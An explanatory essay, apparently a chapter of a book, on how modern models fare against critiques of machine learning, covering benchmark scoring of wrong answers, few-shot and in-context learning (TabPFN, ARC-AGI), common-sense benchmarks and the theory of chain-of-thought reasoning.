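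Kalai and colleagues argue that later training hasn't solved the problem because most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark every answer right or wrong, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than no answer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini by accuracy, with 20.6% right compared with 16.0%. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got only 20.8% wrong because it declined to answer most of the questions.

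The old remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and no answer earns 0, then answering with a probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) on average. This is positive only if p is above L/(1 + L). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can abstain more often when the penalty is higher.

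They tested this in February 2026 on four models that were then among the best. They also tried a simple way to reduce false answers, in which the model answers twice and declines to answer if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows each model's results without and then with this check. The first two columns are for ordinary questions, with the wrong answers calculated from the published scores. The last column is the average score when the question stated a penalty of 1.

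| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score with stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced wrong answers for every model, but it also lowered accuracy, so a developer who wanted to top an accuracy ranking would leave it out. When the question stated a penalty, the check improved every model's score. Stating the penalty also helped without the check. Grok 4 scored 0.22 when the question mentioned the penalty, and would have scored 0.02 under the same penalty if the question hadn't mentioned it.

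The models were still badly overconfident. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. To follow a rule such as "answer only if you are 90% sure", a model must be able to judge how likely it is to be right.

The experiment shows that tests with stated penalties would reward developers for using such a check. It does not show that developers would adopt the check, or that training on such tests would make models more honest in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so tests that state a threshold are less realistic than ordinary questions. Their scoring also treats an answer only as right, wrong or missing, so a useful hedge such as "probably in the autumn" gets no credit.

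## Can a model learn from only a few examples?

Most tasks have a pattern that a model can learn from examples, though some don't, such as guessing a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. In the 2010s, critics complained that neural networks needed far too many examples to find the pattern. Krizhevsky's 2012 network trained on about 1,200 photographs per category, whereas a child who has seen one giraffe at the zoo can usually recognise the next one. Critics took this gap as a sign that people don't learn by fitting a function to labelled examples, or at least not only in that way.

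### One drawing of a new letter

Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum measured the gap in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015). They used handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, many of them obscure. Each question showed one drawing of an unfamiliar character, then 20 different characters from the same alphabet drawn by someone else. The task was to pick the match. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

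| Learner | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Lake and colleagues' program | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Network trained to compare pairs of drawings | 8.0% |
| Standard image network | 13.5% |

The program treats a character as a sequence of pen strokes. It infers which strokes probably produced a single drawing, then calculates how well each of the 20 candidates fits them. Its designers supplied the idea of strokes, and the program had learned from 30 other alphabets what strokes usually look like and how they join.

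The networks of 2015 made two to three times as many mistakes as people, which was fair evidence for the critics. But none of the four learners worked from only one example. The people had been reading and writing for years, and the networks had trained on other alphabets. How many new examples a learner needs depends on what it already knows, and engineers have found two main ways to give a network useful prior knowledge.

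### Transfer

The older way to learn from a few examples is transfer, which means reusing what a network learned on one task for another. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories first computes many intermediate numbers that respond to features such as edges, fur and wheels, then uses them to compute its final scores. Engineers can ignore the final scores and use the intermediate numbers as a description of the photograph. Similar things tend to get similar descriptions, even if they belong to none of the 1,000 categories.

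One example of each new category may then be enough. Suppose each description has two numbers, and a photograph of an okapi gives (0.8, 0.3) while one of a tapir gives (0.2, 0.7). A new photograph gives (0.7, 0.4). Its squared distance is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 from the okapi and 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.34 from the tapir, so the software classifies it as an okapi. Real descriptions contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the comparison works the same way. The guarantee for a finite list of rules implies that choosing among rules this simple takes fewer examples than choosing among all the rules a whole network can represent.

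Transfer fails when the old features don't separate the new categories. A network trained on animals and vehicles may represent a harmless mole and a melanoma almost identically, so one example of each won't help it tell them apart. Engineers can continue training the network on photographs of skin, but that takes more labeled examples.

### Putting the examples in the input

With in-context learning, the labelled examples become part of the model's input, and the model predicts the label of a new case without any change to its weights.

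Ordinary supervised learning can teach a network to learn from a few examples if each training example is a small data set. The input is a few labelled cases and one unlabelled case, and the target is the correct label for the unlabelled one. Because the training examples come from different tasks with different rules, the network can lower its loss only by using the labelled cases in each input.

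A toy version shows what the network ends up computing. Suppose every case has one yes-or-no input and a yes-or-no label. In half of the training tasks the label equals the input, in the other half it is the opposite, and noise flips 10% of the labels. Before seeing any labelled case, the best prediction is 50%. Now the network sees one case with input "yes" and label "yes". The chance that this is an "equal" task rises to 90%, so for a new case with input "yes" the probability of the label "yes" is

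0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A second case that agrees with the first raises this to 0.89, but further cases cannot raise it above 0.9 because of the noise. Cross-entropy is lowest when a model outputs the true shares, so training on enough of these tasks pushes the network towards these figures. Statisticians call the calculation behind them Bayesian inference. The network's outputs come to match the results of that calculation, although the network never carries it out explicitly.

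One or two examples are enough here because the network has learned that only two rules are likely. For the same reason, if the label has nothing to do with the input, the network will still answer 82% after one example, when the right answer is 50%.

Language models pick up in-context learning without being deliberately trained for it, because the text they learn from is full of small tasks. In a list of countries and their capitals, for example, the first few lines show what the next one should contain. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, reported that a few worked examples in the input often improved the model's answers.

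### TabPFN: learning to read tables

TabPFN, Prior Labs' family of models for tables, is the clearest case of deliberate training for in-context learning. A bank might have a table with one row per past loan, columns for income, debt and age, and a label that records whether the borrower defaulted. The bank would usually train a new model on that table. TabPFN instead takes the table and rows for new applicants as input, and predicts whether each applicant will default.

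All of its pretraining data are artificial. A program makes each data set roughly as follows:

1. It draws a random causal model, a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence which others.
2. It gives each variable a random formula for calculating its value from the variables that influence it.
3. For each row, it feeds in random numbers at the start of the diagram and works out the rest.
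4. It picks some variables as columns and one as the label, then hides the label in some of the rows.

The network trains by predicting the hidden labels, and then the program makes another data set. The variables have no names or real-world meaning. The network learns how columns tend to relate to a label when causes, noise and irrelevant variables are mixed together, as they are in most real tables.

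*TabPFN-3* (2026), Prior Labs' report on the version it released in May 2026, describes a network that processes a table in three stages. The network first looks at each column separately, which lets it judge whether an income of 50,000 is high or low for that table. It then condenses each row into a single list of numbers. Finally, it uses attention to share information among the labelled rows and pass information from them to each unlabelled row. Attention computes how relevant each row is to another and weights the information accordingly. Networks built mainly from attention are called transformers, and they include nearly all large language models.

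For classification, the prediction is a weighted average of the labels in the table. If an applicant resembles three past borrowers with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first and third defaulted, the predicted probability of default is 70%. The weights come from a softmax, so they always add up to 1. This design also lets the model handle categories it has never met, since it needs only the labels in the table. (A limit of 160 categories remains, for other reasons.)

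The network therefore fits and predicts in one pass, without running gradient descent on the bank's data. The software normally makes several such passes on rearranged or rescaled versions of the table, however, and averages the predictions.

The first TabPFN could handle only about 1,000 rows of clean numbers. TabPFN-3 handles a million rows with 200 columns, or 1,000 rows with 20,000 columns, using a network of fewer than 60 million weights. Prior Labs reports that a single pass through the network beat every other model on TabArena, a standard collection of prediction tasks, including models that engineers had tuned and combined. On larger tables, it also beat gradient-boosted trees that had been tuned for eight hours. Gradient-boosted trees, which had been the default method for tables for decades, are series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier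 ones.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) provides some outside confirmation of the company's tests of its own product. The researchers compared 33 methods for predicting whether a borrower defaulted, using 14 data sets, and 27 methods for predicting the share of the money that the lender lost, using seven data sets. TabPFN-3 and a similar model, TabICLv2, had the best average results, even though the researchers did not tune them.

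Their advantage was largest when there were few loans or when very few borrowers had defaulted. This is because, as in the toy example, prior knowledge matters most after one or two examples. With thousands, a method that started with less knowledge can find the same pattern in the data. Small samples matter a lot to a bank offering a new kind of loan, because it can't wait for hundreds of customers to default before it estimates the risk.

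### Puzzles that each have their own rule

Tables of loans resemble one another, so good results on them don't show whether a model can learn something unfamiliar from a few examples. François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and then a grid whose "after" version is missing. The change might be that every shape falls until it hits something, or that the largest shape takes the colour of the smallest. The solver has to work out the rule and produce the missing grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so practice on other puzzles helps only with ideas the puzzles share, such as symmetry, counting and objects.

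Almost all AI systems did badly at first on the second version, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's competition, found that people with no training can solve all of its tasks, while the best of 1,455 teams scored 24%. A year later, four teams passed 85%. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an account of the results announced on 4 December. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, evaluates these entries without internet access, so they can't use models such as GPT or Claude. The best commercial models do slightly better. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

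One of the top systems shows how about three examples can be enough. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes software in which several copies of an open language model write small programs to turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid, run them, and revise them based on what went wrong. The software scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Many wrong programs would also fit the three pairs, so the model has to propose sensible ones. It learned what is sensible from earlier training, which in some of Frieder's entries included reinforcement learning.

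### Games without instructions

The third version removes even the examples. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (25 March 2026) introduced hundreds of small games with no instructions, rules or stated goals. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. It has to try the actions to find out what they do and what counts as winning. The player therefore collects its own data on what causes what, using each move as a small experiment.

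The score depends on how many actions a player needs on each level compared with people who are new to the game. ARC Prize set this baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who finished the level. A player scores 100% by finishing every level in no more actions than the median. At launch, the best AI systems scored 0.26%.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was close to the maximum in one of two test setups. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other uses the provider's own memory features, which preserve the model's earlier reasoning between moves and compress it when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different amounts of reasoning:

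| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With its reasoning preserved, the model did about equally well at every level of effort. The games and the weights were the same in both columns, so the model struggled in the standard setup mostly because it lost what it had found out. Newer models show similar gaps. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the memory features and 70.3% without them, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard setup with 81.2%.

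Low scores from earlier in the year partly reflected the same problem. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.78% in July, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a threefold improvement from preserving the model's reasoning and compressing long histories. Zeng and colleagues went further and had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. On the public games, this raised the same model's score from 13.33% to 95.35%. They replayed the games with poor results at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score, which inflates the result slightly, but not enough to explain a gain of that size.

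With the memory features and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after AI systems could finish the games. Astra invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. The human players had no scratch pad, so the comparison isn't perfectly even. The measure also counts only actions, however much computing the model does between them.

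ARC-AGI-3 is still a narrow test. ARC Prize points out that its games are deterministic, with fixed mechanics and goals, and does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. Developers can also train models on the public games and others like them, so the rise from 0.26% to nearly 100% in six months may come partly from practice. The hidden games would still have had unfamiliar rules, which the models worked out as they played. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, aimed at tasks that require inventing new ideas.

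### Getting better with practice

Learning a job takes longer than learning a puzzle, and it requires remembering lessons from one attempt to the next. The research group Epoch AI tests this kind of learning with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the part used in the test. The model gets the rulebook, plays repeatedly, and is told that only its last attempts count. It can take notes, which matter because the software regularly compresses the record of earlier play.

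The first results, in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), were poor. Scores stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 playthroughs, far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that an expert achieved. The models kept making the same tactical mistake of losing too many cards to attacks, and the day ends when the player's deck is empty. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 cards per round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. They also tried few of the available decks, although they had been told that most playthroughs were for learning. Even a guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

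That finding held for only a few months. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two to three. Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (Ou and Yen, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it wants to measure learning across the whole game rather than the discovery of one trick.

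The models' learning still seems to level off early. Epoch AI stopped running 18 playthroughs because models did little better with 18 than with ten, whereas people can need dozens to master the game. An outside audit in July found that the models' notes often contained contradictions and were filled with anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. Epoch AI found that more capable models take better notes and learn more, and says that better software around the models might increase the gains.

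Gradient descent stores what a model learns in its weights, where it stays, but a model that learns in context loses a lesson once the text recording it is gone. A bad summary of that text can therefore erase hours of experience. The gap between ARC-AGI-3's two setups showed the same weakness.

### Does pretraining only move the cost?

Sceptics can reply that none of these models really learns from a few examples, because a fair count would include the examples used in pretraining.

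A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to an estimate from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. Chinchilla, a language model that was not especially large, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is roughly a trillion words, or 10,000 times as many as the child hears.

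The two totals aren't directly comparable, though. Chinchilla's training text covered law, chemistry and programming in more detail than any child could read, so part of the difference reflects knowledge that the child doesn't have. Children also learn from what they see and touch, and from people who respond to them. But this can't fully explain how they learn language from so many fewer words, because children born blind also learn to speak fluently.

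Defenders of the models also argue that evolution gave children their own pretraining. This is partly right, since a newborn's brain is not a random network, and evolution could have passed on a very good way of learning and some useful expectations about the world. But the human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or some 750 megabytes for the whole body, which is too little to hold anything like the contents of a trillion words. By comparison, Chinchilla's 70 billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. On language, then, the sceptics are right that people get much more out of each example.

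Their claim that pretraining only moves the work elsewhere is weaker. Developers pretrain a model once, and every later task benefits. Prior Labs pretrained TabPFN on a great many artificial tables and no real data, so the work consisted of computing and the human effort of designing a good generator. A bank with 300 loans doesn't have to collect more to make up for that pretraining. Labelled loans are the scarce resource for the bank, and it needs fewer of them when it uses TabPFN.

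Some researchers are trying to reduce the total amount of training data instead. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on about 1,000 puzzles, with no other data. It solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1, the first and easiest version of the test, but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a later model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. That is well below this year's winning score but above the 2025 winning score.

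## Does learning from labelled examples give a model common sense?

The ARC-AGI puzzles and games contain everything a player needs to work out their rules, but people interpret everyday situations using knowledge that nobody states. Common sense is this unstated everyday knowledge of objects, people and causes. If a neighbour says "I left the ice cream in the car", you know that it has probably melted and that the neighbour didn't mean to leave it there. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) includes knowledge of beliefs, emotions, social norms and likely consequences in common sense.

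### Why labels seemed unable to supply it

Critics thought that labelled examples could not teach common sense, partly because it is so broad. People can label a million photographs with the animals in them, but nobody can list in advance every question someone might ask about a tub of melted ice cream. Language models avoid this problem because their labels come from the training text itself.

The other reason, which also applies to language models, is that people seldom write down what everyone knows. Researchers call this reporting bias, and sheep are a common example. Suppose a collection of texts mentions 950 white sheep and 50 black ones. The writers state the colour of 40 of the black sheep but only ten of the white ones, because readers will assume a sheep is white. Of the 50 sheep with a stated colour, 80% are black. A model that learned only from the phrases stating a colour would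 minimise its loss by giving "black" a probability of 80%, and more text of the same kind would not correct this.

*The World of an Octopus* (2021) found a similar pattern in real text by comparing large text collections with people's judgements of objects' colours. By most measures, the text matched those judgements better for objects that come in several colours than for objects with one typical colour, which writers have less reason to mention.

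But a model can learn the colour of sheep from more than the words next to "sheep". Children's books and quizzes state obvious facts, and writers compare clouds to sheep. Many current models also train on photographs, which show the colour even when the caption leaves it out. The argument shows that counting phrases is a poor way to acquire common sense, but experiments are needed to find out whether a large network can do better.

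### The Winograd schema test

In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that seemed to require common sense. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recount its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Each question comes from a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large" and the same sentence with "small" instead of "large". The task is to decide what "it" refers to.

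An object fits in a container only if it is smaller than the space inside. So "too large" must describe the trophy, and "too small" must describe the suitcase. Most readers work this out without noticing that the sentence is ambiguous.

Levesque and colleagues designed the pairs so that simple statistics wouldn't solve them. The software gets one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A rule such as "pick the nearest noun" gives the suitcase as the answer for either sentence, so it is right half the time. The same is true of any other clue that doesn't depend on the changed word. The designers also ruled out pairs in which the changed word alone suggests the answer. For example, they would reject a sentence such as "The racing car passed the school bus because it was going fast", since "fast" often appears near "racing car".

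Systems did poorly on the test for several years, and none did much better than chance in a 2016 competition. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first better-than-chance result on the original collection came in 2018, at 57.1%. Kocijan's team reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another team reached 90.1% that November.

Pretrained language models improved results on this test. Such a model can answer a question by comparing two versions of the sentence, one with "the trophy" in place of "it" and one with "the suitcase", and choosing the more probable version. The method is still statistical, but the probabilities depend on the whole sentence, so changing "large" to "small" can reverse the answer. The 2019 systems were also trained on labelled sentences of this kind.

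The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would produce clever tricks rather than understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's creators, concluded that Hofstadter was right and that solving these puzzles is no substitute for common-sense reasoning. They also found the test hard to check. For instance, word counts may give an answer away in some texts but not in others. These are good reasons not to treat a score of 90% as proof of common sense, but they don't show what the models had learned.

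### WinoGrande and its filter

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues suspected in *WinoGrande* (2019) that the original questions contained cues their writers hadn't noticed. Earlier work had found that 13.5% of the questions could be answered from word associations alone. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, and "repaired" is associated more with roofs than with trees. Software that used these associations and guessed on the remaining questions would score about 57%, so they can't by themselves explain a score of 90%, though subtler patterns might explain more.

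To remove such patterns, the researchers paid online workers to write about 77,000 new questions, and other workers checked them. About 53,000 passed. The researchers used 6,000 of these to prepare RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and had it turn each remaining question into a list of numbers. They then filtered the questions in rounds:

1. Train 64 simple classifiers, each on the numbers for a different random set of 10,000 questions.
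2. Test each classifier on the questions it did not train on.
3. Remove up to 500 of the questions that at least 75% of the classifiers got right.
4. Repeat until a round removes fewer than 500.

In one discarded question, a monkey loved balls but ignored blocks because it found them "dull". A classifier can solve this by matching the negative word with the thing the monkey ignored. In a question that survived, Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time to get ready for school.

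On the 12,282 questions left after filtering, people scored 94%. The best models scored 59.4% after training on 800 labelled questions and 79.1% after training on 41,000. More labels helped, but about 50 times as many added only about 20 points. The filter also removed questions that were easy for RoBERTa, one of the models tested, so RoBERTa's low score was partly due to the selection.

*WinoWhat* (2025) reports that GPT-4 later scored 87.5% with only a few worked examples in its input. This suggests that most of what a model needs for these questions comes from pretraining rather than from tens of thousands of labelled puzzles.

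### Knowledge or leaked cues?

These results could mean either that the knowledge was in the text after all, or that the models found the answers another way, from accidental cues or from having seen the questions before. The second possibility is serious because the original Winograd questions have been on the web for years, and hundreds of articles about AI cite the trophy sentence.

Rewording the questions is one way to tell the two apart, since a model that relies on exact phrasing should do worse on a paraphrase. Gevers and Daelemans tested 23 open models on WinoGrande and three other common-sense benchmarks, and on a reworked version of each. Two of the reworked versions paraphrased the questions, and the other two removed flawed questions. The ranking of the models stayed much the same on every benchmark except WinoGrande, where the exact wording seems to have mattered more. But an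 unchanged ranking is only weak evidence of knowledge, because rewording could lower every model's score by the same amount.

Their other, more demanding test checked whether benchmark scores help predict how well a model does on other tasks that require common sense, even after accounting for the model's size and its scores on grammar, mathematics and science questions. The scores should help only if they reflect common sense and not just cues in the benchmarks. They improved predictions most clearly on two of the eight tasks, one about characters with false beliefs and one that required tracking physical events. They predicted performance poorly on sarcasm and speakers' emotions.

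The benchmark scores carry some information about common sense, but too little to support a claim that a model has it in general. Even benchmarks about social situations didn't predict performance on social tasks especially well. Some of the failures may be noise, since the emotion task had only 31 questions. The models also came from older families, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

New questions are a better safeguard against memorisation. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote easy questions between May and June 2026, keeping only those that at least one of five current models got wrong at least once. They also made three variants of each. The final exam has 544 questions, and the top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to get every variant right on every try, their average fell to 85.8%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra,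 scored 92.4%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

Memorised answers can't explain such high scores on new questions. The models evidently have the relevant abilities but don't always apply them. But only 16 of the 544 questions are in the common-sense and physical reasoning category, so the exam is mainly evidence about easy questions in general.

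### Everyday questions in text

The best models now do about as well as ordinary people on written questions. SimpleBench has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of them with a trick. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* notes that the designers meant the questions to be easy for people and hard for models.

| | Score |
|---|---|
| o1-preview (2024) | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 76.4% |
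| People | 83.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro (September 2026) | 86.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 86.6% |

The two older model scores are from SimpleBench itself, and the newer ones are from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026). The figure for people comes from nine participants who answered 25 questions each. With 225 answers, chance could move that figure by about five points either way, so the models' three-point lead could be due to chance. The models' improvement since 2024 is far too large for chance to explain.

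Comparisons with human scores can also make models look worse than they are. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) re-examines a claim that language models understand simple statements less well than people do, and argues that the original comparison overestimated people and underestimated the models.

The mistakes that remain in text often come from a rule of thumb that is usually right. Suppose someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Walking is good advice for most short trips, but the car has to be there. A model may have learned what a car wash is for and still recommend walking, much as an image classifier may rely on grass to recognise a cow. *BrainBench* (March 2026) collected 100 questions of this general type. The best of eight models got 80.3% right, and average accuracy in the hardest categories was 40%. The paper attributes the errors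 to such surface rules rather than to missing knowledge of the world.

### Everyday questions about photographs and video

Models are much further behind people when they have to interpret what they see. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions about things that a photograph or silent video implies but doesn't show directly, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why a man stops running after a bus. The model answers in its own words, and the answer has to meet every point on a list written by people.

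| Questions about | People | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time and causes | 97.0% | 58.2% |
| Objects and space | 94.9% | 53.6% |
| Social situations | 89.1% | 46.1% |
| Patterns and context | 89.2% | 55.6% |
| All | 93.1% | 53.6% |

Google's Gemini 4 Argon later scored slightly higher overall, at 55.4%, according to Scale Labs. Social questions were the hardest category for 21 of the 25 models in the original study. But when a question asks what people feel or intend, the answer counted as correct is the one the annotators agreed on, which may not be what the person in the video was thinking.

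The selection of questions favours people somewhat. The researchers kept only 522 of 3,466 draft questions, and every reviewer of a question had to approve it. This removed many questions that people would disagree on, which could explain why people score 93% rather than, say, 85%, but not why the best models score about 55%.

The study also removed the pictures to check whether the wording of the questions revealed the answers. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%, so the wording reveals very little.

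Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows some typical mistakes. When asked whether two more books would fit on a library shelf, three leading models answered that there was too little space, although the gaps were big enough. They also described a flag as blowing from right to left when the wind was blowing it towards the camera. They mistook the people around an aircraft in a hangar for visitors, overlooking the open access panels that identified them as crew. Each model gave the same wrong answer on all three tries.

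### Which errors remain

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. In 53% of them, the model misread something visible, such as an object's size or the direction it was facing. Another 41% involved something the picture only implied, such as a person's motive or an object hidden behind another. In the remaining 5%, the model had the right facts but drew the wrong conclusion.

Much of the gap therefore comes from errors in seeing rather than a lack of everyday knowledge. A model that gets the width of a space on a shelf wrong may still have learned that a book needs a space at least as wide as itself. The 41% are harder to dismiss, because filling in what a scene leaves out takes common sense.

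Longer reasoning did not reliably help. On questions about what had happened before a scene, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell from 64% to 50% when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from "high" to the next level. Letting the models look again helped more. Claude Fable 5.1 improved from 41.2% to 57.7% on a subset of 388 questions when it used software that let it work through a task in many steps. Across four combinations of model and software, wrong answers fell from 944 to 759. The models found cues they had missed and identified more objects correctly.

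The software hardly reduced one common error, in which models treat two things that overlap in a picture as if they were lined up in space. This happened 102 times without the software and 101 times with it. Zooming in on a flat image doesn't recover the missing depth. People looking at the same image lack that depth too, but they can usually work it out, perhaps because they have spent years moving among real objects.

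None of these tests involves a robot. The robot models that fold laundry and make espresso trained on recordings of those tasks, so their success is better evidence of skill than of common sense. Unlike a model that receives a single photograph, a robot that can't tell whether a book will fit on a shelf can move its camera or try to push the book in.

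## Can a model trained to predict the next word reason?

Many problems take several steps, each using the result of the one before. Critics doubt that a language model can solve them, because picking the next token looks more like the snap judgements of Ng's one-second rule than like reasoning.

This doubt combines three questions. The first is whether a network can compute the answer in a single prediction. If it can't, it may still be able to reach the answer through a chain of predictions, where each token it writes becomes part of the next input, so the second question is whether such a chain would work. The third is whether gradient descent will find weights that produce the chain, which it may fail to do even if they exist.

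### What a single prediction can compute

To predict one token, a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all positions in the text at once, using the previous layer's output. The open model Qwen3-32B, for example, has 64 layers, so the number of operations it can carry out in sequence to predict one token can't grow with the length of the question.

A simple example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. A person can read from left to right and keep a running answer, changing it at every 1. For 101101, the running answers are odd, odd, even, odd, odd, even. With 1,000 bits, this method takes 1,000 steps in a row, far more than 64 layers allow.

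A shallower method is to add up all the bits at once and check whether the total is odd. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a transformer by hand that computes parity in one pass. Other tasks seem to have no shallow method. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone swaps pairs of cups many times. A result that William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 implies that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can find the ball in one pass for swap sequences of every length, if a widely believed conjecture about circuits is true. A particular transformer may still manage short sequences.

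In practice, language models fail at parity too when they have to answer immediately. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller model trained for the task. Without written steps, both models' answers were close to random guesses.

### Writing down the steps

With a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. It runs all its layers again for each new token, so 1,000 written steps allow at least 1,000 operations in a row. To compute parity, each step needs only the last running answer and the next bit, so the model has only four cases to learn.

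Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that transformers can solve more problems when they write out steps before answering. If the number of steps can grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Models seem to rely on the written steps for parity. Xu, Yu and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the final answer from a model's internal numbers while the model was still counting. In the model trained for the task, the probe was right 51% of the time after the second-to-last digit and 97% after the last. If the model had computed the answer internally beforehand, the probe should have found it earlier. But on general-knowledge questions, the probe could often predict a rough version of the answer within the first few tokens.

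Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved that written steps make even very simple models powerful. His models are linear, which means that they score each possible next token by a weighted sum of the input. A linear model can't compute the parity of even two bits in one step, but it can if it first writes down one intermediate bit, c:

| Bit a | Bit b | c (1 if a + b is at least 2) | a + b − 2c | Parity |
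|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | even |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | odd |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | odd |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | even |

Both steps are weighted sums followed by a choice between two tokens. The choice matters because it turns the sum into a definite 0 or 1 that the next step can use. A linear model can imitate any computer program by chaining such steps, and the number of tokens it needs grows only polynomially with the program's running time.

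Written steps also make the program easier to learn. Suppose the label is the parity of some unknown subset of 100 bits, and the training data contain only inputs and final answers. There are about 10³⁰ possible subsets. A guess that is wrong about one bit gives the right answer half the time, no better than a guess that is wrong about fifty. Gradient descent therefore has no signal that a guess is close, and Malach cites proofs that the number of steps it needs grows as 2ⁿ for n bits. (Other methods can solve the problem quickly when the labels contain no errors.) If the data include the running answers, each one is easy to learn because it depends only on the previous one and at most one more bit.

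Longer chains make each step simpler. Computing the parity of 100 bits takes 99 steps if each step combines two values, and 25 if each combines five. Each step of the shorter chain is much harder to learn, because there are about 79 million ways to choose up to five values from 100, but only about 5,000 ways to choose up to two.

Malach also trained a small network without attention to multiply two four-digit numbers, with the whole calculation written out in its training data. It got 96.9% of new problems exactly right. GPT-4 scored 5.3% at the time, though it had no special training for the task.

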